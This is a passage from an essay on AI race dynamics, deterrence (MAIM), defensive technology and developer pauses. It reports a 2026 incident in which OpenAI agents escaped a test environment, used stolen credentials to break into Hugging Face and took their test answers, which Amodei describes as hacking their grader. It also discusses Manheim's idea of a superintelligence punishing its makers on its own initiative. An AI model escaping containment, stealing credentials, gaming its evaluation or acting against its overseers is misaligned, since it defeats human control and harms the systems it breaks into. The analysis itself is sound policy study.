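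C ≥ (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1

and to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15)(e^B − 1)L − 1

These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". The figures below are for a winner-takes-all race in which luck matters little (W = 1, σ = 0.1).

- *Preemption.* Both states race. Between equal rivals, this happens when C is below about 1.6.
- *Trust.* Each state pauses if it expects the other to. For equal rivals, C lies between about 1.6 and 8.9.
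- *Safe Harmony.* Both pause without needing assurance. For equal rivals, C is above about 8.9.
- *Subversion.* The front-runner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If the front-runner would win 88% of the time, this happens when C lies between about 1.4 and 3.6.

These thresholds are surprisingly low. Equal rivals would both pause without a treaty if they thought catastrophe was ten times as bad as supremacy was good. The thresholds fall further when luck plays a larger role. Doubling σ lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2 for equal rivals. A smaller winner's advantage also makes restraint easier, so a credible promise to share the gains might reduce the pressure to race.

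Much depends on the assumed 15% chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues chose this figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents give at least a 10% chance to outcomes about that bad. The 15% is their judgement about a wider class of disasters than extinction, including permanent loss of control. They also assume that the risk is the same whether or not the winner had a close rival, which leaves out the extra danger of a close race. And they assume that a racing state can gain speed only by giving up safety. If it could move faster by spending more, the temptation to race would be greater.

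Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly fear loss of control. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on catastrophic AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and several then set up AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence of what leaders would give up for safety, since a government gives up very little by signing a declaration.

### Why rational rivals fail to agree

States can miss an agreement that would benefit them all. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, notes that because war is costly and risky, there is usually some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. He finds two main reasons rational states might still fail to reach it. They have private information about their strength and resolve, with reasons to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

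In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering" and gave the warning little weight. Fearon explains that Russia had reason to sound determined whether or not it meant to fight, so the warning revealed little about its intentions. Ten years earlier, Russian leaders had felt almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance. Japan knew much more about its own army than Russia did, but a state that reveals its strengths and plans can lose the advantage they give it.

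Rivals can't tell from a state's announcement whether it has really paused its AI work. The obvious remedy is to inspect its laboratories, but inspectors might also learn military secrets, or techniques that would help their own side catch up. Katzke and Futerman take this trade-off between transparency and security from earlier work on arms control. They expect it to be milder for superintelligence, because a giant project to build it would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI.

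In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Roussel and colleagues build on, teams that know more about each other's progress may take greater risks. By contrast, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that prolonged uncertainty about who is close to AGI invites miscalculation, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Her argument appears in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The two views conflict less if one separates information about progress from information about compliance. A state may be calmer if it knows that its rival is keeping an agreement, but more tempted to rush if it learns that the rival is only a month ahead.

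The commitment problem would remain even if both sides knew everything. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving it 60% of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem the more serious of the two. The leading state could promise to share its wealth and leave its rivals alone, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had a decisive strategic advantage, so a rival might prefer to act before then.

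### Ways to make a promise credible

Assadi collects several proposals that might help. The simplest is for states to place large sums in escrow with a third party, which confiscates the deposit of any state that breaks the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing against a restrained rival gains a state 2.5 points. If racing always cost it a deposit worth more than that, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But 2.5 points is a quarter of the value of winning. If winning means dominating the world, no deposit could be that large, and the winner could probably take its deposit back by force. Escrow seems better suited to smaller promises, such as allowing inspectors in or reporting accidents.

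Cryptography might reduce the problem of private information. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a state might one day prove that it had respected a limit without disclosing what its computers were doing. The proof could cover only the computers the state had declared, so its rivals would still have to look for hidden ones.

AI systems might help states bargain by working through complicated offers and foreseeing consequences that tired or angry leaders miss. But they would also tend to favour some choices over others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic dilemmas, includes a scenario in which a defence minister must choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up development, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. This is only one scenario, but it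 suggests that a government's choice of AI adviser could affect whether it reaches an agreement.

Rivals could also build an enforcement system together. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", robots that would carry out an agreement even if their makers later changed their minds. Each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the design. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but secretly approved fakes. The winning program could pass an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

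In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, David Manheim (2026) proposes a different enforcer: the superintelligence itself. Manheim wants a widely endorsed public statement, made in advance, that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence that shared ordinary human values would know of this statement, perhaps from its training data, and might refuse to reward its makers or might even punish them. Anyone considering cheating would have to worry about that before starting.

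The proposal requires almost no resources, and Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives somewhat. It would deter only people who expect to build an AI with a conscience, not an obedient one. Manheim replies that an AI indifferent to broken promises would be untrustworthy and therefore disastrous for its makers, but a ruler who wanted total obedience might disagree. The proposal also relies on an AI that judges and punishes states on its own initiative, which is hard to reconcile with people keeping control of AI.

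### What Alanya's fishers had that states lack

The Turkish fishers of Alanya, Assadi's example of coordination without a ruler, used much simpler tools. Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to explain why lotteries for fishing sites can work. Once the draw has given every boat a place, going there is each fisher's best choice as long as the others go to theirs. The lottery is fair and raises the expected value of the whole catch. The state still had some part in the arrangement, since the fishers lodged a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the local gendarmes.

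Cooperation of this kind can fail even on a small scale. Berkes (1986), in *Local Level Management and the Commons Problem*, recorded about 100 registered fishers and 45 small boats at Alanya in the late 1970s. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Elinor Ostrom's book also covers two other Turkish fisheries, Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir, which suffered from overfishing. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* notes that Ostrom worked out many of her ideas in small, tight-knit communities, and treats it as unsettled whether those ideas apply to the open ocean.

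The main obstacle to restraint on AI is how much a state could gain by cheating. The number of parties matters less, since there are only two superpowers, compared with 45 boats in the fishery. A fisher who steals a good spot gets one day's catch and has to face the neighbours the next morning. A state that secretly builds superintelligence might become so powerful that no rival could ever hold it to account.

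In a repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, any round may bring AGI and end the game. While AGI is unlikely in any one round, states can sustain restraint by threatening to race permanently if the other side ever does, provided that careful development benefits them more than racing in the meantime. As AGI comes closer, those benefits matter less, and a state that starts racing is more likely to win before its rival can retaliate. Rivals can therefore keep an agreement most easily while AGI is still distant, which is also when leaders find it hardest to take the danger seriously.

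### Sceptical leaders, domestic politics and companies

In all these models, states hold back only if their leaders believe in the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers and rewards, which they list among the model's limits. Suppose one leader accepts the figures in the trust dilemma (p at 12%, r at 10%), while the other thinks p is 3% and r is 2%. The sceptic will race whatever the believer does. The believer, knowing this, will race too, because racing then gives −9.8 and holding back gives −14.5. One sceptical leader is therefore enough to start a race, even if the danger is as great as the believer thinks.

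In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI will free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, winning the race would gain a state less than many racing states suppose, so they have less reason to race. But this reduces the rivalry only if the leaders on both sides agree with him.

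Some leaders say they see a danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and that Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. By Fearon's reasoning, such remarks are weak evidence of what anyone will do, because the speaker risks little by making them.

States are not single actors, either. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces an election every four years and may sacrifice the country's long-term interest to win. In his 1995 article, Fearon sets aside wars that benefit leaders but harm their people, although he thinks such wars are very important in practice. Personal motives could matter in an AI race too. One reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that building superintelligence quickly might determine whether an individual decision-maker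 dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Someone who thinks this way will value winning far more than the state does.

Companies are racing too. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Kreps, says that commercial rivalry already leads AI firms to cut corners on safety and security, and that their competitive positions shift within weeks or months. Abraham and colleagues leave this out because they assume that governments guide their firms. A company may also care less than a state about harm to the public. If its managers rated a catastrophe at −30 instead of −100, racing against a rival that holds back would be the better choice until r reached 20%, compared with 7.3% for the state in the example.

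A government can deal with part of this problem without any foreign government's consent. It can set rules that bind every AI company in the country, which stops those companies from undercutting one another on safety. But the companies may object that such rules would give a foreign rival the lead. The strength of that objection depends on which of the three games the two states are in, and their leaders may disagree about that.

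## Deterrence and defence as substitutes for agreement

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI has options besides racing the rival or trusting it. It could threaten to wreck the rival's project, or make itself so hard to attack that the lead matters less. Neither option requires an agreement, so if either worked reliably, states could avoid war and domination without common rules, and much of the case for global governance would no longer hold.

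### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival nearing dominance, whether it thought the rival would control a superintelligence or lose control of one. If every state expects sabotage, none gains by trying to dominate through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any first strike brings a devastating reply.

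Sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest measures gives the other side chances to back down. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another which projects they would find intolerable, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

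The strategy's other two parts are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means that states track advanced chips and protect the files that make up a trained AI model from theft, to keep both from terrorists and other rogue groups. Competitiveness means that states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and make their chip supply less dependent on Taiwan.

MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM relies on sabotage before a rival finishes its project. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, because MAIM makes striking first the policy. Replying to the plan's critics in *AI Deterrence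 Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the threat has to come early. A first strike on a nuclear-armed state pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the victim's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only for a prize above 910, but at 90% a prize of about 12 is enough. The model assumes that whoever first builds an AGI it can control dominates everyone else completely. The loser then cannot retaliate, so deterrence no longer restrains the winner.

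Nuclear deterrence may survive superintelligence. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that states can keep nuclear launch systems off any network, and that even a mostly successful attack on these systems could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. If deterrence does survive, losing the race to superintelligence would be less terrible, and states would have less reason to sabotage the leader.

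If the assumption is right, MAIM can work only under four conditions:

- Rivals can see a dangerous project and tell it apart from ordinary AI work.
- Both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack.
- Sabotage comes in time and does enough damage.
- The exchange stops short of war.

### Seeing the project and agreeing on a line

A better algorithm is harder to detect than a large data centre. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model in January 2025 after spending far less than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

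Arnold distinguishes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and react too late. A government that thinks missing a real threat would mean permanent subjection will tolerate many false alarms. Like inspection, spying has the drawback that it can reveal a rival's methods.

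Hendrycks and Khoja answer that misjudgement is a danger in any race to superintelligence and that MAIM did not create it. This is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a world that has no such race. But a policy of attacking early makes each false alarm more dangerous, so MAIM has to prevent enough false alarms to outweigh the added harm from those that remain. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would, because a state that can threaten sabotage can demand inspections in exchange for holding back. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a similar argument in the original plan circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and needs a believable threat to get the inspections.

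Hendrycks proposes "intelligence recursion" as the red line, meaning that a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors with no people involved. But AI's share of research is rising gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. A state could approach full automation in steps that each seem too small to fight over, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

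Red lines can deter even when they are vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be, or taken down the power grid. The comparison with AI is only partly reassuring, because a blackout happens all at once and an attacker gains little from causing half of one, whereas each further step in automating research is useful in itself.

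Deterrence also depends on rivals having time to respond. MIRI warns that a recursion could move too fast for any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between its start and superintelligence. MIRI would avoid the question by drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of compute. Rivals could check compliance with that line far more easily, but it would delay many of the benefits of AI.

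### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI developers can go back to a saved copy of a model, so an attack on its training may only delay the project by weeks. In the war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both continued more slowly. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

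Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. The biggest data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A state that has to protect every site against attack has less to spend on research, and may choose slower methods that worry its rivals less.

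If so, deterrence works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which shares two authors with the *Triple Risk* paper, warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. States would then have to threaten missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that anyone who favours MAIM should want American laboratories not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. This conflicts with the nonproliferation part of the strategy, because security weak enough to let in Chinese intelligence may let in criminals too.

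Sabotage may itself provoke a war. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, cites a 2018 American policy review that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, but they think it might if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat of sabotage is therefore least believable early on, when limited sabotage might be enough, and becomes more believable as leaders grow more fearful and run short of time.

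Delaney puts numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead:

- a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence
- a 60% chance, given that, that China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months
- a 60% chance, given both, that the United States backs down

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's sabotage succeeds and the United States does not back down. Not all of these cases would mean war, since the United States might continue at better-protected sites, but the figure is uncomfortably large compared with the chance of success. These are one analyst's rough estimates, and the premises affect one another. If China expects the United States to retaliate, for example, it is less likely to attack.

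### Reassurance and resilience

Several analysts would rather make rivals less afraid of each other and less vulnerable. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and protects its own. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to survive the arrival of AGI, whichever country develops it first (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026). According to a July 2026 RAND paper, a country that loses the race to advanced AI might still pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes.

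These plans fit a world in which superintelligence arrives unevenly over many years. Mazarr expects this and so sees no single moment at which one state could disarm the rest. If progress accelerates sharply once AI does most of the research, protected power stations and spare data centres may not be enough. Hardening would also make sabotage more difficult, so a state cannot fully adopt both this approach and MAIM.

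*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading state could reassure its rivals. The state could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, use hardware that keeps the systems from acquiring certain capabilities, or restrict which officials may use them. Delaney similarly suggests an AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to build a replacement without that safeguard. But he finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind the United States after it had won. This is the commitment problem that Fearon identified as a cause of war.

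### When deterrence becomes governance

Hendrycks and Khoja largely share Barnett and Scher's suspicion that deterrence would come to resemble a treaty. They write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They describe deterrence as "scaffolding" for agreements that states could enforce, and hope it will hold for some years until something better replaces it. Delaney also thinks a standoff could last for years only if each side could check that the other was complying.

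Suppose the United States and China both understand that neither may fully automate AI research. Each watches the other, at first through spies and later through inspectors, and sabotages any project that breaks this rule. The rule binds the states able to build advanced AI, and they can verify and enforce compliance. It therefore meets the definition of global governance, even if nobody has written it down.

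It would be a crude kind of governance, because each power would judge its own case and the other 190 or so countries would have no say in where the line went. The Cold War offers a precedent for improving on it. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union no longer relied only on fear and tacit understandings. Although still enemies, they signed treaties that year in which each promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

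Deterrence might replace a treaty for a while, but it could not replace shared rules for long, because without them two frightened governments would each have to guess correctly about the other's computers.

### Defensive advantage

If protecting oneself were much easier than attacking others, states would not need even tacit rules. This was the third of Assadi's conditions, and his example was the Andaman Islands, which the sea once protected. One group of islanders, on North Sentinel Island, still lives apart from the rest of the world, but its isolation now depends on the restraint of a stronger power, India, whose government forbids visits.

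Distance may again protect people in space. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. He also mentions the possibility that the physics of space favours defenders even before then, though he does not claim to know which side technology will ultimately favour. This does not help a country that a rival can reach with a missile in half an hour or a computer virus in less than a second.

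On Earth, people would have to build the advantage. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his plan for this *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He wants inventors to focus on technology that protects people without giving more power to central authorities. *d/acc* (2025) illustrates the idea with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already stopped two pandemics. Buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the new virus after a software update, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when their devices tell them to, and the disease disappears within two months.

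Such a plan can work even if every layer of protection is imperfect. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. Filters that halve transmission reduce that to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that prevent 60% of the infections they would have caused, the number falls to 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96. Each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, so the outbreak shrinks.

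Buterin also favours defence for a political reason. He expects easy attack to cause constant conflict until the strongest party rules everyone, and he thinks small and democratic communities do best where defence is easy.

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that defences might not be ready in time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people cannot build all these protections first. His preferred answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all renewed their permission every week. One of the best-known advocates of decentralisation would therefore accept global governance, enforced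 by hardware, if liability were not enough.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom presents the opposing case in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No one has drawn one yet, but people have no way to uninvent a technology.

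Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from sand, metal and electricity. Even if only a few people wanted to destroy a city, cities might have become impossible to live in. He calls this danger "easy nukes". In another kind of danger, powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating, for example because striking first would let them win safely. A superintelligence that could disarm every rival would create nearly the same incentive.

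Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that for almost any possible action, someone will take it. Bostrom does not claim to prove the hypothesis, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

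Bostrom doubts that defensive technology or campaigns to change people's motives could cope with the worst cases. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, he thinks states would need preventive policing that could stop nearly every attempted attack. One country that failed to police its own territory could endanger all the others, so this would also need strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that continuously sends sound and video to a monitoring centre. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Bostrom presents the tag as an extreme possibility and discusses its dangers, including tyranny.

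Buterin quotes the freedom-tag scenario as a warning about central control. In *d/acc* he replies that the authorities are often the source of the danger. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. Safety laws also tend to exempt the armed forces, which he considers the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI. This is a strong argument against giving one agency control over everything, but it does not show that air filters and secure software could stop every weapon a small group might invent.

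### How much defence would be enough

Imagine 100 actors (states, companies or terrorist groups), each with a 0.01% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. If the chances are independent and stay the same, the probability of getting through 50 years is

(1 − 0.0001)^(100 × 50) ≈ 61%

Defences that cut each actor's chance tenfold raise this to about 95% over the first 50 years. That is a very large improvement for people alive today, but the figure falls to 61% after 500 years. Reaching 99% over the first 50 years would take roughly a fiftyfold cut.

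It also falls back to 61% if the same technology becomes cheap enough for 1,000 actors instead of 100. Bostrom's extreme case involves far more actors. With a million, even the reduced chance of 0.001% each would mean about ten catastrophes a year. Defence can keep up with a moderately dangerous technology as long as the number of people who can use it does not grow too quickly.

Gaps in defence matter as much as its average strength. Suppose half the original danger came from engineered diseases and half from cyberattacks. Perfect protection against cyberattacks would still leave only a 78% chance of getting through 50 years.

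The calculation leaves out correlation. Others might learn from one successful attack how to carry out their own, and a near miss might frighten governments into better protection.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI will often help attackers more than defenders. In biology, a small group might release an engineered virus long before anyone could vaccinate the world against it. The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, because a software owner can use the same AI as an attacker to find flaws, and can do so before release. The outcome also depends heavily on how quickly people install fixes. A phone can update itself overnight, but a hospital scanner or a water plant may run for years on old software.

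In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident as evidence that AI systems, in pursuit of a reward, knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. The break-in is also good evidence that AI agents can get into a real company's systems and that their developer may fail to contain them. It is much weaker evidence that attackers have the overall advantage, because we can't tell from one break-in how many attacks AI has helped defenders stop.

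Defenders who rely on AI also acquire a new weakness. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate leading AI systems, possibly including those that guard networks. The effects will most likely be uneven. Large technology companies may become safer, while hospitals, small firms and poor countries that cannot quickly repair their systems become easier targets.

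MAIM needs rivals to be able to break into AI projects. If defenders had a general advantage in cyberspace, ordinary people would be safer from criminals, but the superpowers would lose the mildest form of sabotage and might have to rely on missiles.

### What deterrence and defence leave unsecured

Deterrence could help people keep control of AI by preventing the kind of research they would find hardest to follow. It would not stop ministries and companies from handing decisions to AI one at a time, since no rival would attack them for that. Good defences could contain an AI that tried to spread through other people's computers, but a society that left those defences to AI would still have to be able to trust that AI.

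Deterrence reduces the risk of one kind of war by threatening another, and the danger is greatest when leaders misread each other. Defence looks safer because it leaves an attacker with less to gain, but a missile shield, for example, would let its owner attack without fear if it could stop any retaliation.

Even if deterrence stopped every state from using superintelligence to take over the world, each government could still use weaker AI to dominate its own people. Strong national defences might even help a dictator by protecting the regime from outside pressure. The decentralised tools Buterin insists on partly address this problem, since private communications and secure devices can protect people from their own government.

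Both deterrence and decentralised defence would need constant effort to last. Deterrence weakens as developers learn to train powerful AI on fewer chips, in smaller buildings that rivals cannot find, and defenders have to respond to each new method of attack. But mistakes in a decentralised system tend to stay local, and a country with bad protections can copy a neighbour with better ones, whereas two superpowers that misjudge a red line may not get a second chance.

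Sharing wealth is a separate problem. Even if no state could conquer another and no small group could destroy civilisation, the owners of AI could still keep nearly all the income it generated. Open-source vaccines and cheap air filters could reach people in every country and would be worth a great deal to them, but they would not provide an income. Tight controls on chips could even widen the gap between rich and poor countries if they kept computing power from poor countries as well as from terrorists.

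## What AI developers can do without a treaty

Deterrence and defence leave AI developers to decide how fast they build. At present these are a handful of companies, and in 2026 the heads of several of them said development was too fast. A company that wants to slow down can pause alone, try to make its rivals compete on safety, agree common standards with them, promise to pause if they do, or ask governments for rules that bind everyone. How much it can achieve depends largely on its lead over rivals.

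### The break-in at Hugging Face and the staff letter

Much of the pressure to slow down came from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

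In its safety policy, OpenAI had already promised to pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts thought the model in this episode might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. The company did shut down the research model involved, and Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, mentions a two-week pause in training. OpenAI responded, but it was up to the company to judge whether its own promise applied.

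On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, because none existed. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

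Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, write that the letter implicitly claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an ability to slow it down is a good remedy. They are unsure about all three claims but still favour preparations that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small. Critics quoted in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) asked why companies needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

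### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei went further and called on companies to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which, as he describes it, a swarm of agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. His forecast is speculative, but the attack had already shown that OpenAI lost control of its agents for a while.

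The plan has three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outsiders, from a body such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
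- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, for legal reasons.
- *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, and work out how to check that those states comply.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Companies can start work on common standards on their own, but only governments can carry out the last step.

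Within a day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Two other AI leaders replied without committing their companies to anything. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Hassabis had already proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could lead to a joint slowdown if it found serious risks (Semafor, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*).

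### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops and the rival carries on, the lead is gone in six months. It could instead work at half speed, and then the lead would last a year, but in that year it would make only six months' progress. More generally, a company that works at a fraction *s* of its rival's speed uses up a lead of L months in

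L / (1 − s) months

and by then it is always exactly L months behind where it would have been. A six-month lead therefore buys six months of delay, however the company spreads it out. It buys less if the rival is speeding up, and more if the rival was making progress mainly by copying the leader.

According to Amodei in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A leading company acting alone could therefore delay for only a few months before its American competitors caught up. If all American companies slowed down together, they could delay for six to twelve months before Chinese models caught up. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to make AI safer, so even a joint delay would reach the low end of that range at most.

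He would extend the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from stealing American models or training their own on those models' outputs. This could work for a while, but it means the slowdown relies on state power even before anyone negotiates with China.

Short pauses are possible without a treaty. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Anthropic used the time to move people to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal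 systems. That seems worth a six-week delay. But a company with a lead of a few months could take either pause and stay ahead, so the pauses are weak evidence that either company would accept a delay that let a competitor overtake it.

### Promising to pause if others do

In June 2026, before the attack, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company's view that a lone pause would change which company led without giving society a way to decide anything. He also notes that in 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, but no company paused.

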